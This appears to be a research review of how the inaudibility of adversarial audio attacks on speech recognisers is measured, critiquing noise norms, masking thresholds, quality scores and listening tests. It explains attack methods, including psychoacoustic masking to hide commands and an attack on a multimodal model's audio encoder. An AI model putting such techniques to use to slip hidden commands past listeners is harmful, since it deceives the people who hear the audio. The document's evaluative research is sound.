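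The comparison also mixes the average levels used for rooms and voices with the peak levels used in these papers. In the example above, the peaks differ by 32 decibels, but the average levels differ by only 16 to 20. With conversation at 60 decibels, that smaller difference corresponds to a background of 40 to 44 decibels, well above the 30 of a quiet room.

The decibel figures reported by Neekhara and colleagues add little to the limits they set on the perturbation's peak. The average relative loudness on the test set was −41.86 decibels with a limit of 100 and −32.32 with a limit of 300. The difference of 9.54 decibels matches a tripling of the peak, so the perturbations evidently reached their limit both times, and the decibel figures are those limits expressed relative to speech with a typical peak of about 12,400.

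Verbal descriptions of these limits are no more precise. Hussain and colleagues write that earlier attacks meant to be imperceptible used a limit of 400, and they describe their own tests at 500, 1,000 and 4,000 as "significantly more audible to the human ear". That description covers both a limit of 500, which is less than 2 decibels above 400, and a limit of 4,000, which is 20 decibels above it.

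Researchers have since become more doubtful that universal perturbations, the kind to which Neekhara and colleagues applied the −32 figure, are imperceptible. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested them on noise-removal software and found that they could only slightly worsen the output while staying imperceptible, which it describes as consistent with earlier evidence that universal audio perturbations are generally perceptible. A survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), lists norms and SNR as measures of imperceptibility but calls human perception "the most direct metric".

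### Equal decibels, different noise

A user study tested directly whether noises with the same decibel figure sound equally bad. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, made two noisy versions of each recording. The noise in one version kept the same strength throughout:

Δx = γ · x̄ · r

Here r is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, x̄ is the average value of the recording, and γ sets the strength. For the other version, they multiplied each random number by the recording's own sample at that moment, so that the noise rose and fell with the voice:

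Δx′ = γ · (x ⊙ r)

The researchers set both noises to the same maximum level in decibels. Twenty students heard the original and the two noisy versions, and chose the noisy version that sounded closer to the original. The researchers prepared 60 pairs at three strengths, and each student judged at least four pairs. The students chose the version whose noise followed the voice 98%, 100% and 96% of the time at the three strengths.

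So two perturbations with the same peak can sound very different, though it is less clear why. Zhang and colleagues credit temporal dependency, the way each moment of a recording depends on the moments before it. But perturbations with equal peaks can also contain different amounts of noise. A noise that follows the voice reaches its maximum only when the voice does, and is weak the rest of the time. For the recording in the example, with a peak of 10,000 and a root mean square of 1,500, it would have about 1/44 of the power of the steady noise. And because the random numbers average one half, half of what the researchers added is a faint copy of the speech rather than noise. The students may have preferred this version simply because it had much less noise.

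Either explanation counts against the peak-based figure. An SNR would have reflected the difference in power, but not where the noise falls, and noise is easier to hear in a pause or in a frequency band that the voice doesn't occupy. In the quiet stretches of three sample recordings, the steady noise lowered the correlation with the original to between 0.92 and 0.96, while the correlation stayed above 0.99 with the noise that followed the voice.

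### Distances between activations

Since recognisers turn sound into features, it is natural to measure distance there instead. One option is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of activations. Another is cosine similarity, which compares their directions:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Distances in the model's features depend on choices that affect neither the sound nor the transcript. If an engineer multiplied one activation by ten and divided the weights applied to it in the next layer by ten, the model would transcribe every recording exactly as before. But distances at that layer would change, and some pairs of sounds would switch places in a ranking by distance.

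A small distance in the model's features can go with a large audible change because training rewards a recogniser for discarding whatever is not needed to produce the text. If a man and a woman read the same sentence, a layer near the output may represent the two recordings almost identically, though nobody would confuse the voices. The extreme case is metamers, which *MAME*, a study of vision, defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For hearing, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides the direct evidence in the experiment described earlier, where people failed to hear words in sounds that a model treated as spoken words. At the matched layer, the distance between such a sound and the real word is close to zero, so even a very strict limit on distance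 would not exclude it.

Feather and colleagues searched for these sounds on purpose, and an ordinary recording with nearly the same activations would plausibly sound similar. But an attacker also searches on purpose, and a search that rewards a small distance in feature space may find sounds of this sort. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports a similar result for a computed intelligibility score. The researchers altered the input of noise-removal software until its output scored above 0.5 for similarity to chosen speech, but listeners could make out "at most a faint robotic hint" of that speech.

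A large distance between a model's features also need not mean a large audible change. Each layer can amplify small differences in its input, and attackers look for the input changes that the network amplifies most. *SoundBreak* trained one attack directly to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and altered audio in the encoder of VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos. For the same altered audio, the similarity fell to 0.50 in that encoder but only to 0.62 in a separate network for tagging sounds, and it stayed at 0.70 or more in two other models.

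### Two distances that disagree

*SoundBreak* also measured how much each attack changed the audio, using one distance measure taken from image research and another computed on the waveform. A reader's judgment of the attacks can depend heavily on which measure they look at.

The researchers started with a recording of ringing bells and reshaped it into a ten-second perturbation, using six different objectives and a seventh that combined the six. They added each version to audiobook recordings, repeating it for longer clips, and measured the rise in WER on the large version of Whisper, which they had not used to build the attacks.

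| What the attack optimised | Rise in WER | LPIPS | Scale-invariant SNR | Error energy relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower probability of the correct answer | 0.972 | 0.22 | −11.48 dB | 14.1 times |
| Different output from the audio encoder | 0.959 | 0.08 | −1.77 dB | 1.5 times |
| All six objectives together | 0.491 | 0.14 | −6.23 dB | 4.2 times |
| Less attention to the video | 0.100 | 0.07 | −1.02 dB | 1.3 times |
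| Random attention | 0.062 | 0.06 | 0.05 dB | 0.99 times |
| More attention to the audio | 0.047 | 0.06 | 0.33 dB | 0.93 times |
| Different activations in later layers | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.56 dB | 0.88 times |

A rise of 0.972 means about 97 percentage points. The last column follows from the scale-invariant SNR by arithmetic.

To apply Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) to sound, the researchers drew the log-mel spectrograms of the two clips as grey pictures and gave them to a network trained on images. LPIPS compares the network's activations at several layers, weights the differences and adds up their squares, so zero means no difference. It was designed for judging ordinary pictures, and its assumptions don't hold for spectrograms. Moving a shape up a little hardly changes a photograph, but in a spectrogram it changes the pitch. A faint line across an empty part of the spectrogram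 may look negligible but sound like a whistle. The researchers cite an earlier study that used LPIPS to assess reconstructed audio, but they ran no listening test of their own to show how different two clips with an LPIPS of 0.08 sound.

The scale-invariant SNR works on the waveform and ignores overall volume. It finds the multiple of the original that best matches the altered clip, treats everything left over as error, and compares the two energies:

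SI-SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖matching part‖² / ‖error‖²)

At 0 decibels, the error has as much energy as the matching part. At −1.77 decibels, it has 1.5 times as much.

The encoder attack's change appears subtle when measured by LPIPS, but its SI-SNR suggests that there is more perturbation than recording. The seven attacks rank in almost the same order on both measures, which differ on whether any of the changes is small. The researchers describe an LPIPS of up to 0.08 together with an SI-SNR above zero as low perceptual distortion. Yet even the gentlest attack in the table has 88% as much error as signal, compared with 1% at an SNR of 20 decibels.

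The limits on the perturbation also suggest that it was loud. The researchers scaled the samples to lie between −1 and 1, and allowed the perturbation peaks of 0.3 to 1.0. On the whole-number scale used earlier, 0.3 is about 9,800, almost 40 times the peak of 250 in the worked example. People may still be able to follow the speech over the bells, but they would almost certainly notice the added sound.

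*SoundBreak* also concludes from these figures that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of a distortion and not to its structure. The rankings give this some support, because the attacks fall in the same order by WER as by SI-SNR, except that the second and third change places. However, those two are a serious exception. The combined attack has nearly three times the error energy of the encoder attack and a higher LPIPS, but raises the WER only about half as much.

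The attack that reduces attention to the video is an even better comparison. It started from the same bells and has nearly the same LPIPS and error energy as the encoder attack, but it raises WER by 0.100, compared with 0.959 for the encoder attack. The size of the perturbation cannot explain this nearly tenfold gap. Xie and colleagues found the same thing at a much lower level, where white noise and their attack had equal power but very different effects. The appendix to *SoundBreak* attributes the encoder attack's effect to "structured vulnerabilities in the audio representation", which fits the numbers better than the conclusion in the main text.

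### Speech rebuilt from altered features

In the attacks described so far, the attacker adds a signal to the recording, and subtracting the original recording recovers that signal. Some newer attacks instead convert the speech into features, alter the features, and use a neural network to generate a new waveform from them.

The new waveform may differ from the old one at every sample even if it sounds the same. For example, if a 250-hertz tone is delayed by a thousandth of a second, a quarter of its cycle, nobody could tell the two recordings apart by ear. But subtracting one from the other leaves an error with twice the energy of the tone, for an SNR of −3 decibels. The scale-invariant SNR falls to minus infinity, because no part of the delayed tone matches the original. Rebuilt speech can contain many such shifts, at different frequencies and moments, so a low SNR no longer shows that there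 is audible noise.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes one of these attacks. A frozen network, WavLM, turns the recording x into features E(x). The attack adds a perturbation δ to them, and a vocoder V, a network that generates sound from features, produces the altered recording:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

The researchers limit δ to a fraction ρ of the size of the features:

‖δ‖ / ‖E(x)‖ ≤ ρ

They measure size here as the square root of the sum of the squared entries and set ρ to 0.1. A second term in the optimisation penalises jitter from one moment to the next and extra energy above 6,000 hertz.

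On the small version of Whisper, the attack raised the WER from 4.75% to 75.43%. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that targets the recogniser and kept everything else, the WER was only 6.6%, which shows that the vocoder did not cause most of the increase. Both sets of recordings came from perturbations within the same 10% limit in feature space, though not necessarily at the same distance, so the radius alone does little to determine how accurately Whisper transcribes a recording.

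The researchers measured sound quality with NISQA, a network that predicts listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. The altered speech scored 3.53 and the originals 3.71. The researchers also had ten volunteers listen, which is better evidence than the single spectrogram mentioned earlier. The volunteers judged 86% of 100 pairs of clean and altered clips to be indistinguishable, so they heard a difference in at least some pairs. When they heard altered clips alone, they noticed no significant distortion in 92%. Their transcripts of the altered speech had a WER of 5.47%, so they understood nearly all of it.

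Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, used a similar design for a different purpose. Their system, AudioShield, alters a caller's speech so that an eavesdropper's recogniser fails but the person on the other end still understands. It adds the same perturbation to every recording's features, which are numbers inside the speech synthesiser VITS. It limits the perturbation's maximum norm to τ, the same kind of limit used for the highest peak of a perturbation in the waveform.

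Jin and colleagues offer a proof that this limit protects the sound. Suppose the decoder, which turns the features into a waveform, never changes its output by more than a times the change in its input. Then no sample of the two waveforms differs by more than r, with a probability of at least

1 − min(1, a²τ / r²)

This guarantees nothing for small r. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.5, the formula gives zero until r exceeds about 0.71a. The largest difference between two samples is also a maximum norm, which describes rebuilt speech badly, as the delayed tone shows. A small maximum difference would be reassuring, but a change can be inaudible even when the difference is large.

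Jin and colleagues' measurements are more useful than the proof. They considered SNR unsuitable for rebuilt speech, so they used NISQA and human listeners instead. Unaltered recordings scored 3.99 on NISQA, and AudioShield's output scored 2.45. In a separate comparison of speech models, VITS scored 3.84, so most of the drop probably comes from the perturbation and not from rebuilding the speech. Forty-nine listeners gave AudioShield's output an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 1.56 for a version of Neekhara and colleagues' universal noise that Jin and colleagues built for comparison. AudioShield clearly sounds better than that noise, but its changes are still noticeable. The researchers required only that the person on the other end could follow the speech.

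The limit τ was a poor predictor of quality. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the NISQA score from 2.45 to 1.72. Even with τ fixed at 0.5, the average score ranged from 2.02 to 2.55 across perturbations built around ten different phrases.

AudioShield's 0.5 is also not comparable with the 0.1 of *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, because the first limits the largest entry in the features of VITS and the second limits the total size of a change relative to the features of WavLM. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* acknowledges that there is no meaningful way to match norms across such different attacks. To compare its attack with older ones, the researchers dropped every setting that scored below 2.5 on any of three automatic quality measures and kept the most damaging of the rest. Clean speech scored between 3.07 and 3.76 on the same measures, so an attack could pass this test and still sound noticeably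 worse than the original.

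## Models of hearing and automatic quality scores

Norms and signal-to-noise ratios don't account for how people hear. Audio engineers have long needed measures that do, because an MP3 encoder has to discard detail that listeners won't miss, and a telephone company wants to know how a line sounds without hiring a panel of listeners each time. Researchers who study attacks have borrowed tools from both fields. A masking model predicts whether a louder sound will hide a fainter one, while an automatic quality score predicts how listeners would rate a recording. Papers cite both as evidence that people can't hear a change, but only the masking model predicts whether they can.

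### Computing a masking threshold

The masking threshold is a model's estimate, for each frequency and moment, of the level below which louder sounds will hide a quieter one. Qin and colleagues computed it for each recording and used it to shape their perturbations.

They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and started a new window every 32 milliseconds. A Fourier transform gave the strength s(k) of each frequency in a window, at steps of about 8 hertz, which they converted to decibels:

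p(k) = 10 log₁₀ |s(k)/N|²

Here N is the number of samples in the window. An audio file doesn't record how loud anyone will play it, so they shifted the whole scale to put the strongest component at 96 decibels.

Next they looked for maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. A masker has to be at least as strong as its immediate neighbours and the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark is a unit of frequency that follows the ear, as the mel does, and 24 of them cover the main range of hearing. A masker must also reach the threshold in quiet, the faintest level at which people hear a tone when nothing else is playing:

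Q(f) = 3.64 (f/1000)^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6 (f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001 (f/1000)⁴

With f in hertz, this gives 23 decibels at 100 hertz, 3 at 1,000 and −5 at 3,300, near where the ear is most sensitive.

Each masker raises the threshold around it. At the masker's own frequency, the threshold lies 6.025 + 0.275z decibels below the masker, where z is its position on the Bark scale. Towards lower frequencies, the threshold falls by 27 decibels per Bark. Towards higher frequencies it falls more gently if the masker is loud. For a masker of P decibels, with P above 40, the drop is 27 − 0.37(P − 40) decibels per Bark. The formulas give these values for a single masker of 80 decibels at 1,000 hertz:

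| Frequency | Position | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 851 Hz | one Bark below the masker | 44.6 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | at the masker | 71.6 dB |
| 1,166 Hz | one Bark above | 59.4 dB |
| 1,354 Hz | two Bark above | 47.2 dB |

To get the combined threshold θ, the program converts the threshold in quiet and the threshold T from every masker back to powers, adds them up and returns to decibels:

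θ = 10 log₁₀(10^(Q/10) + Σ 10^(T/10))

Two maskers that each give 50 decibels at some frequency therefore give 53 together. Noise-like sounds hide more than pure tones do, but Qin and colleagues cautiously treated every masker as a tone, which keeps the threshold lower.

### How a louder perturbation can be harder to hear

Qin and colleagues added a penalty to the attack's objective for any part of the perturbation above the threshold. With p_δ(k) as the level of the perturbation on the same decibel scale, the penalty for one window is:

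penalty = (1/1025) Σ max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

The sum runs over the 1,025 frequencies that the transform separates. It is a hinge, which means it is zero as long as the perturbation stays under the threshold everywhere and grows with each decibel above it. Making a hidden component quieter does not lower the sum, so the search can give that component as much power as the threshold allows.

A perturbation with more power can then be less audible. Near the masker in the table, a 50-decibel tone at 851 hertz is about 5 decibels above the threshold, so people should hear it. A 58-decibel tone at 1,166 hertz has more than six times the power but is just under the threshold, so the speech should hide it. A maximum norm or a signal-to-noise ratio would rank the audible tone as the smaller perturbation.

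The attack first finds a small perturbation that produces the target transcript, limiting its maximum norm as Carlini and Wagner did. It then drops that limit and relies on the penalty alone. The program regularly checks the transcript, raising the penalty's weight by 20% if the attack still works and lowering it by 20% if it fails.

The optimisation thus trades the penalty off against the success of the attack, and the penalty need not reach zero. Because the penalty is an average, an excess in a narrow range of frequencies adds little to it. One tone 10 decibels above the threshold adds less than 0.01. Qin and colleagues also dropped the logarithm from the computation to keep the optimisation stable, so the penalty measures excess power instead of excess decibels. An excess of 10 decibels over a threshold of 60 then adds 10,000 times as much as the same excess over a threshold of 20, though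 a listener might notice either. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* uses a stricter method for its attacks on noise-removal software. After every step, the program scales down any component that exceeds the threshold.

### What the threshold leaves out

Qin and colleagues' masking threshold for a window depends only on the sound in that window. In human hearing, a loud sound also makes the ear less sensitive for a short time afterwards and can hide a faint sound that came just before it. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* models both effects, with masking that fades over 100 milliseconds after a sound and extends only 20 milliseconds before it.

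Accounting for masking over time gives an attack more places to hide its perturbation. In a test on one clip and one noise-removal model, the researchers adjusted several constraints until each allowed about the same damage. Without masking over time, they had to let the perturbation rise 3.6 decibels closer to the basic threshold.

Playback level matters too, and 96 decibels is far above the 60 of ordinary conversation. If a speech component at 1,000 hertz plays at 96 decibels and a perturbation one Bark higher plays at 76, the predicted threshold at the perturbation's frequency is about 81 decibels, so the perturbation is hidden. Turning the volume down by 26 decibels lowers the speech component to 70 and the perturbation to 50. But the threshold falls further, to about 46, because a quieter masker hides less at higher frequencies. By the model's formulas, the perturbation therefore becomes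 audible.

Loudspeakers and rooms also change the balance between frequencies. Qin and colleagues argue that a room affects the speech and the perturbation in the same way, and they kept the threshold of the clean recording for their attacks in simulated rooms. Their argument works at any single frequency, but a masker and the sound it hides often have different frequencies. A small loudspeaker that loses the bass may remove a low-frequency masker while leaving the higher-frequency perturbation.

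The formulas also don't account for differences between listeners. In the listening test for *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, the average score was close to chance, but individual scores varied substantially.

Its researchers knew that people had detected perturbations in earlier studies based on masking thresholds, so they lowered all thresholds by 12 decibels, and by 16 for the clips they gave to listeners. They heard crackling in a sample clip when they lowered the thresholds by only 8 decibels, but not at the stricter settings. Of the five attacks they tried on their test clip, the one that used Qin and colleagues' thresholds with no margin was the strongest and, to their ears, had the most noticeable flaws.

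Thresholds that work well enough for MP3 files probably need such a margin partly because an attack uses whatever distortion the constraint allows. If the model overestimates masking at some frequency, the attack's search can fill that frequency with perturbation, whereas nothing steers an MP3 encoder's rounding noise towards such errors.

### What the automatic scores predict

Listening panels usually rate speech from 1 to 5, and the average of their ratings is the mean opinion score. Most automatic scores try to predict it. Five of them appear often in papers on attacks:

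| Score | What it was built to predict | Needs the original recording | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) | Quality of speech sent through telephone networks and codecs | yes | fixed formula |
| STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) | How well people understand noisy speech | yes | fixed formula |
| ViSQOL | Speech quality | yes | fixed formula |
| NISQA | Quality ratings collected from listeners online | no | neural network |
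| DNSMOS | Ratings of the voice, the background noise and the overall sound after noise removal | no | neural network |

According to *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), PESQ converts both recordings into loudness spectra, which estimate how loud each frequency seems to a listener. It then compares the two spectra and produces a score between −0.5 and 4.5.

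Some quality scores are designed to work without the original because many practical tasks have no clean original to compare with, as Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*. Someone who builds an adversarial example always has the original, but NISQA and DNSMOS don't use it, so neither can directly measure the difference between two clips. A researcher can score both clips and subtract, but clips of equal quality may sound quite different. For example, a voice note recorded next to a humming fridge and the same note recorded next to an equally annoying computer fan might both deserve a 3, even though a listener could tell them apart.

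PESQ compares the clips, but it predicts how much the difference harms the quality. A listener may notice a faint click and still give the recording the top quality rating, so a PESQ score of 3.0 can't be converted into the percentage of people who would notice the change. STOI is an even less direct measure of audibility because it predicts only whether people can understand the words.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless use PESQ and signal-to-noise ratio as measures of imperceptibility, on the rule that higher values mean a less perceptible change. The rule can rank attacks, but it gives no value at which a change becomes inaudible. They tested attacks on systems that identify speakers by voice, and the results included these:

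| Attack | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| CW₂, weakest setting | 52.99 dB | 4.24 |
| CW₂, strongest setting | 30.44 dB | 2.46 |
| FGSM | 28.53 dB | 2.23 |
| Kenansville | 8.73 dB | 1.87 |

FGSM changes the recording in a single computed step, while CW₂ searches over many steps for a perturbation with little total energy. Kenansville uses signal processing and has access only to the system's decisions. PESQ and SNR rank the four attacks in the same order, but the gaps between the attacks differ greatly on the two measures. SNR falls by almost 20 decibels from FGSM to Kenansville, while PESQ falls by only 0.36. PESQ falls by 1.78 between the two settings of CW₂, although SNR falls by less than 23 decibels.

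*TransferBreaker* shows how such scores can look good for a perturbation that people may hear. Its researchers kept the SNR at 27 decibels or more and analysed about four hours of altered Polish speech. The average STOI was 0.97 out of 1, which they describe as near-perfect intelligibility. PESQ was 3.0, which they call fair to good. They attribute the loss of quality mainly to quiet background noise between words. They think people may faintly hear this noise, although the paper elsewhere describes the perturbations as nearly imperceptible.

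The researchers also checked how evenly the noise was spread over time. The energy of its frames varied by only about 5% around the average, so it should sound like a steady hiss. That makes it less jarring, but it continues through the pauses, when no speech masks it. If the speech plays at 60 decibels, noise 27 decibels lower plays at 33, slightly above the 30 decibels of a quiet room. Whether someone hears it could depend on the room and the headphones, which neither STOI nor PESQ takes into account.

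The PESQ of 3.0 is also higher than the 2.23 that Chen and colleagues report for FGSM, even though the FGSM perturbation is slightly quieter relative to the speech. PESQ therefore can't be inferred from SNR, or SNR from PESQ. The two papers used different recordings and kinds of perturbation, so the comparison can't show which perturbation people would notice more.

### Comparing the scores with listeners' ratings

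Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, tested several scores against human ratings. They needed a score that would fairly compare attacks on speaker recognition that alter a recording in different ways. They made 90 altered versions of 30 speech clips, which were 5 to 15 seconds long. A third had random noise, a third had environmental sounds such as wind, engines or music, and a third had changes based on pitch or rhythm.

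Thirty student volunteers compared altered clips with their originals and rated the similarity from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each score and the ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none.

| Score | Random noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch or rhythm | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-regression score | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
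| NISQA | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Signal-to-carrier ratio | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Maximum norm | −0.67 | −0.54 | 0.07 | −0.41 |

The signal-to-carrier ratio is the same measure as the SNR, but its name also covers added sounds other than noise. A useful result for the maximum norm would be strongly negative, because a larger perturbation should make the clips less similar.

NISQA scores correlated strongly with human ratings for random noise but weakly for changes in pitch or rhythm. Duan and colleagues suggest that NISQA's training data contained noise and environmental sounds but not altered voices. The correlation over all clips is lower than for any single type of change, probably because the same NISQA score corresponded to different human ratings depending on the type. NISQA may therefore rank a noise attack wrongly against one that changes the voice, even if it ranks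 several noise attacks correctly. According to Duan and colleagues, an earlier attack that altered pitch and rhythm used NISQA to measure distance, though NISQA did worst on this type of change in their study.

The signal-to-carrier ratio has a correlation of only 0.25 with the ratings of noisy clips, which is puzzling because the paper also reports that those ratings improved gradually as the noise got quieter. The overall correlation of 0.04 is easier to understand, because some environmental sounds got better ratings at a higher volume than others did at a lower one.

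The speech-regression score did best overall. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, produces the score by predicting human ratings from features of the audio. Duan and colleagues trained it on their own speech samples, following a method that other researchers had developed for music. That training gave it an advantage over NISQA, which they used unmodified. A random forest can reproduce the ratings in its training set almost perfectly, so a fair test uses only clips outside that set.

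Even a perfect correlation in this study would not be evidence about audibility, because volunteers rated how similar the speakers sounded, from very different to very similar. A volunteer could hear a loud engine behind a familiar voice and reasonably answer 7.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* offers a more recent, informal comparison. The researchers applied five automatic measures (STOI, ViSQOL, NISQA, DNSMOS and the word accuracy of Whisper) to recordings altered under their three masking margins. Only NISQA showed a significant difference in quality between the margins, which the researchers took to mean that even the loosest margin does very little damage. But they had heard crackling in their sample clip at that margin and none at the tighter ones, so most of the measures may instead have failed to detect it. One sample can't settle which explanation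 is right, since the scores were averages over many clips and the crackling may have been unusual.

### When a network is the judge

A quality score is most misleading when the attack has optimised it. Like speech recognisers, NISQA and DNSMOS are neural networks, and small computed changes to the sound can shift their output too. An attack that searches for a good score may exploit an error in the network without making the audio sound better, as with distances in feature space.

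*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* tests attacks meant to make noise-removal software output unintelligible speech. DNSMOS, NISQA and Whisper's word error rate all worked poorly as objectives for these attacks, because the software learned to output noise that fooled the scoring network. The same three measures were reasonably effective when used only to assess finished attacks.

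The researchers chose STOI as the objective instead. Lowering it made speech unintelligible, and listeners in their study could transcribe almost none of it. Raising it did not have the opposite effect, as the faint robotic speech mentioned in the previous section shows. A claim of imperceptibility usually depends on a high score for the altered recording, so an attack that optimises STOI and then reports it relies on raising the score, which failed in this study.

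A fixed formula can therefore also be wrong. The researchers also considered mean squared error, the average squared difference between two waveforms. Attacks often produced a large error simply by stopping the software from removing background noise, but the speech remained intelligible.

How much a search can exploit a score also depends on how freely it can change the sound. Duan and colleagues used their speech-regression score both to limit some of their attacks and to measure the quality of the results, which is circular. But the score is a random forest, which provides no gradients, so they tried combinations of changes in coarse steps, such as whole semitones of pitch. This gave them far fewer chances to exploit errors in the score than adjusting every sample of a waveform would have.

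Lin and colleagues adjusted every sample to attack the DNSMOS network. They limited the perturbation's peak to 3% of the recording's, just under −30 decibels. They aimed for a score of 1 if the original score was above 3, and for 5 otherwise. In one example, a recording originally scored 4.06 for the voice, 4.16 for the background and 3.73 overall. A perturbation at −36 decibels lowered all three scores to about 1.

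Lin and colleagues gave 35 participants 30 pairs of clips to find out whether people could hear such changes. One clip was altered in 21 of the pairs, and the clips in the other nine were identical. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked before judging each pair identical or different. No pair received more than ten answers of "different". Two pairs received exactly ten, and one of those was an identical pair.

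These figures suggest that most participants heard little or nothing, while DNSMOS scores could drop from good to the bottom of the scale. The paper's statistical argument is weaker. Each participant gave between 8 and 17 correct answers, and Lin and colleagues compared these totals with the 15 they expected from guessing. But the pairs were unevenly divided, so the total expected from guessing depends on how often a person answers "different". Someone who always answered "identical" would get only nine right.

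The total number of correct answers alone doesn't show whether a participant heard the alterations or guessed. A participant with 17 correct answers might have called eight altered pairs different and all nine identical pairs the same, which would suggest that they heard something. They would also score 17 if they called 17 altered pairs and all nine identical pairs different, which would suggest that they did not. A better analysis would compare how often each participant said "different" for altered pairs and for identical ones.

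Lin and colleagues also tried to make the scoring network more robust by training a new version on altered recordings, each paired with the score DNSMOS had given the unaltered one. On recordings kept out of training, this cut the error caused by perturbations by more than half. However, they had computed those perturbations against the original DNSMOS, and an attacker who wanted a good score from the new network would compute perturbations against that network instead.

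## Listening tests of whether a change can be heard

Lin and colleagues asked people whether two clips were identical. Other researchers ask listeners to match a clip to one of two others, to pick the original out of a pair, or to say whether a single clip contains noise. Guessing and false alarms affect the percentage from each test differently, so the same altered recordings can seem almost inaudible in one test and fairly easy to spot in another.

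### ABX tests and guessing

In an ABX test, a listener hears an original and its altered copy as clips A and B, in random order. Clip X then repeats one of the two, and the listener says which. The answer doesn't depend on what the listener considers noise or how large a difference they think is worth mentioning. A listener who hears no difference has to guess, and will be right half the time.

*Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) used an ABX test to evaluate an attack on a system that checks a speaker's identity. Eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs, and on average they were right 54% of the time. The paper treats the altered clips as indistinguishable from the originals.

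Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose listeners hear the difference in a share d of the trials and guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then:

accuracy = d + (1 − d)/2

Solving for d gives d = 2 × accuracy − 1. Accuracies of 54%, 59% and 75% therefore correspond to hearing the difference in 8%, 18% and 50% of trials, respectively. The formula assumes that people either hear the difference clearly or hear nothing. Real listeners often have a vague impression that makes them right a little more often than chance, so d is useful for rescaling the score but is not a literal count of the differences they heard.

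The result also depends on which version of the original recording listeners hear. In the 2018 study, the researchers rebuilt both clips of every pair from mel spectrograms, using an algorithm that estimates the missing phase, so the 54% describes how well people tell two rebuilt clips apart. Rebuilding speech this way can leave audible flaws, and flaws in both clips may have covered a perturbation that would stand out in the untouched recording.

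### Yes-or-no questions

In a same-or-different test, listeners hear two clips and say whether they differ at all. Some people say "different" more readily than others, so the test needs identical pairs, like those that Lin and colleagues included, to show how often people report a difference that isn't there. If listeners answer "different" for a share b of identical pairs and a share a of altered pairs, the same reasoning as before gives:

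d = (a − b)/(1 − b)

With b at 50%, this is the formula for the ABX test.

In the simplest test, listeners hear a single clip and say whether it contains noise. This is the closest to real life, because the victim of an attack usually hears only the altered copy. But ordinary recordings contain breaths, hum and room echo, so people will report noise in some unaltered clips too. A listener may also hear the perturbation and take it for part of the original recording. A low rate of "yes" answers therefore shows that people rarely noticed anything they would call noise, but they might still hear the change if they could compare the clip with the original.

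### One attack and three questions

Qin and colleagues asked listeners three questions about the same kinds of altered clip. They took 100 of their perturbations, shaped to stay under the masking threshold, and made a matching set with Carlini and Wagner's older method. Both sets produced the target transcript every time. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person 20 tasks about one of the questions.

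The percentages in the table are the shares of "yes" answers, of choices of the original, and of "different" answers. The corrected figures come from the formulas above.

| Question | Rate without audible change | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked perturbation | Corrected, Carlini and Wagner | Corrected, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? | 19% | 66% | 23% | 58% | 5% |
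| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? | 50% | 82% | 66% | 64% | 32% |
| Are these two clips identical? | 15% | 76% | 24% | 72% | 11% |

For the masked perturbations, the corrected figure ranges from 5% to 32% depending on the question. Different people answered each question, which may explain part of the gap. But the second and third questions should give different results anyway. A listener who faintly suspects one clip can still call the pair identical, but if required to choose one of the two clips, will tend to act on the suspicion and will often be right.

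Qin and colleagues consider the first question the most representative of an attack in practice, and they found no significant difference between 23% and 19%. This supports the claim that people who hear a masked clip on its own rarely notice added noise. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the examples are "effectively imperceptible", which the 66% result does not support. The researchers describe that result as 16% better than guessing, but guessing alone would give 50%. Corrected for guessing, people favoured the original in about a third of the pairs. The paper doesn't say how many answers the 66% is based on, but 50 independent answers would be enough to make it significantly better than chance.

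The masking clearly helped. In a direct comparison, people preferred the masked version to Carlini and Wagner's 83% of the time.

### Masked perturbations that work in a room

When Qin and colleagues simulated playback in 100 different rooms by adding echoes, none of the masked perturbations from that test still made the recogniser output the target sentence. They therefore built a second set of perturbations that took the echoes into account, with and without masking, and repeated the listening tests.

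| Result | Clean recording | Masked, built for rooms | Unmasked, built for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target sentence in simulated rooms | not applicable | 50% | 63% |
| Listeners heard noise | 6% | 83% | 100% |
| Listeners picked out the clean original | not applicable | 89% | 97% |
| Listeners called it different from the original | no rate given | 71% | 95% |

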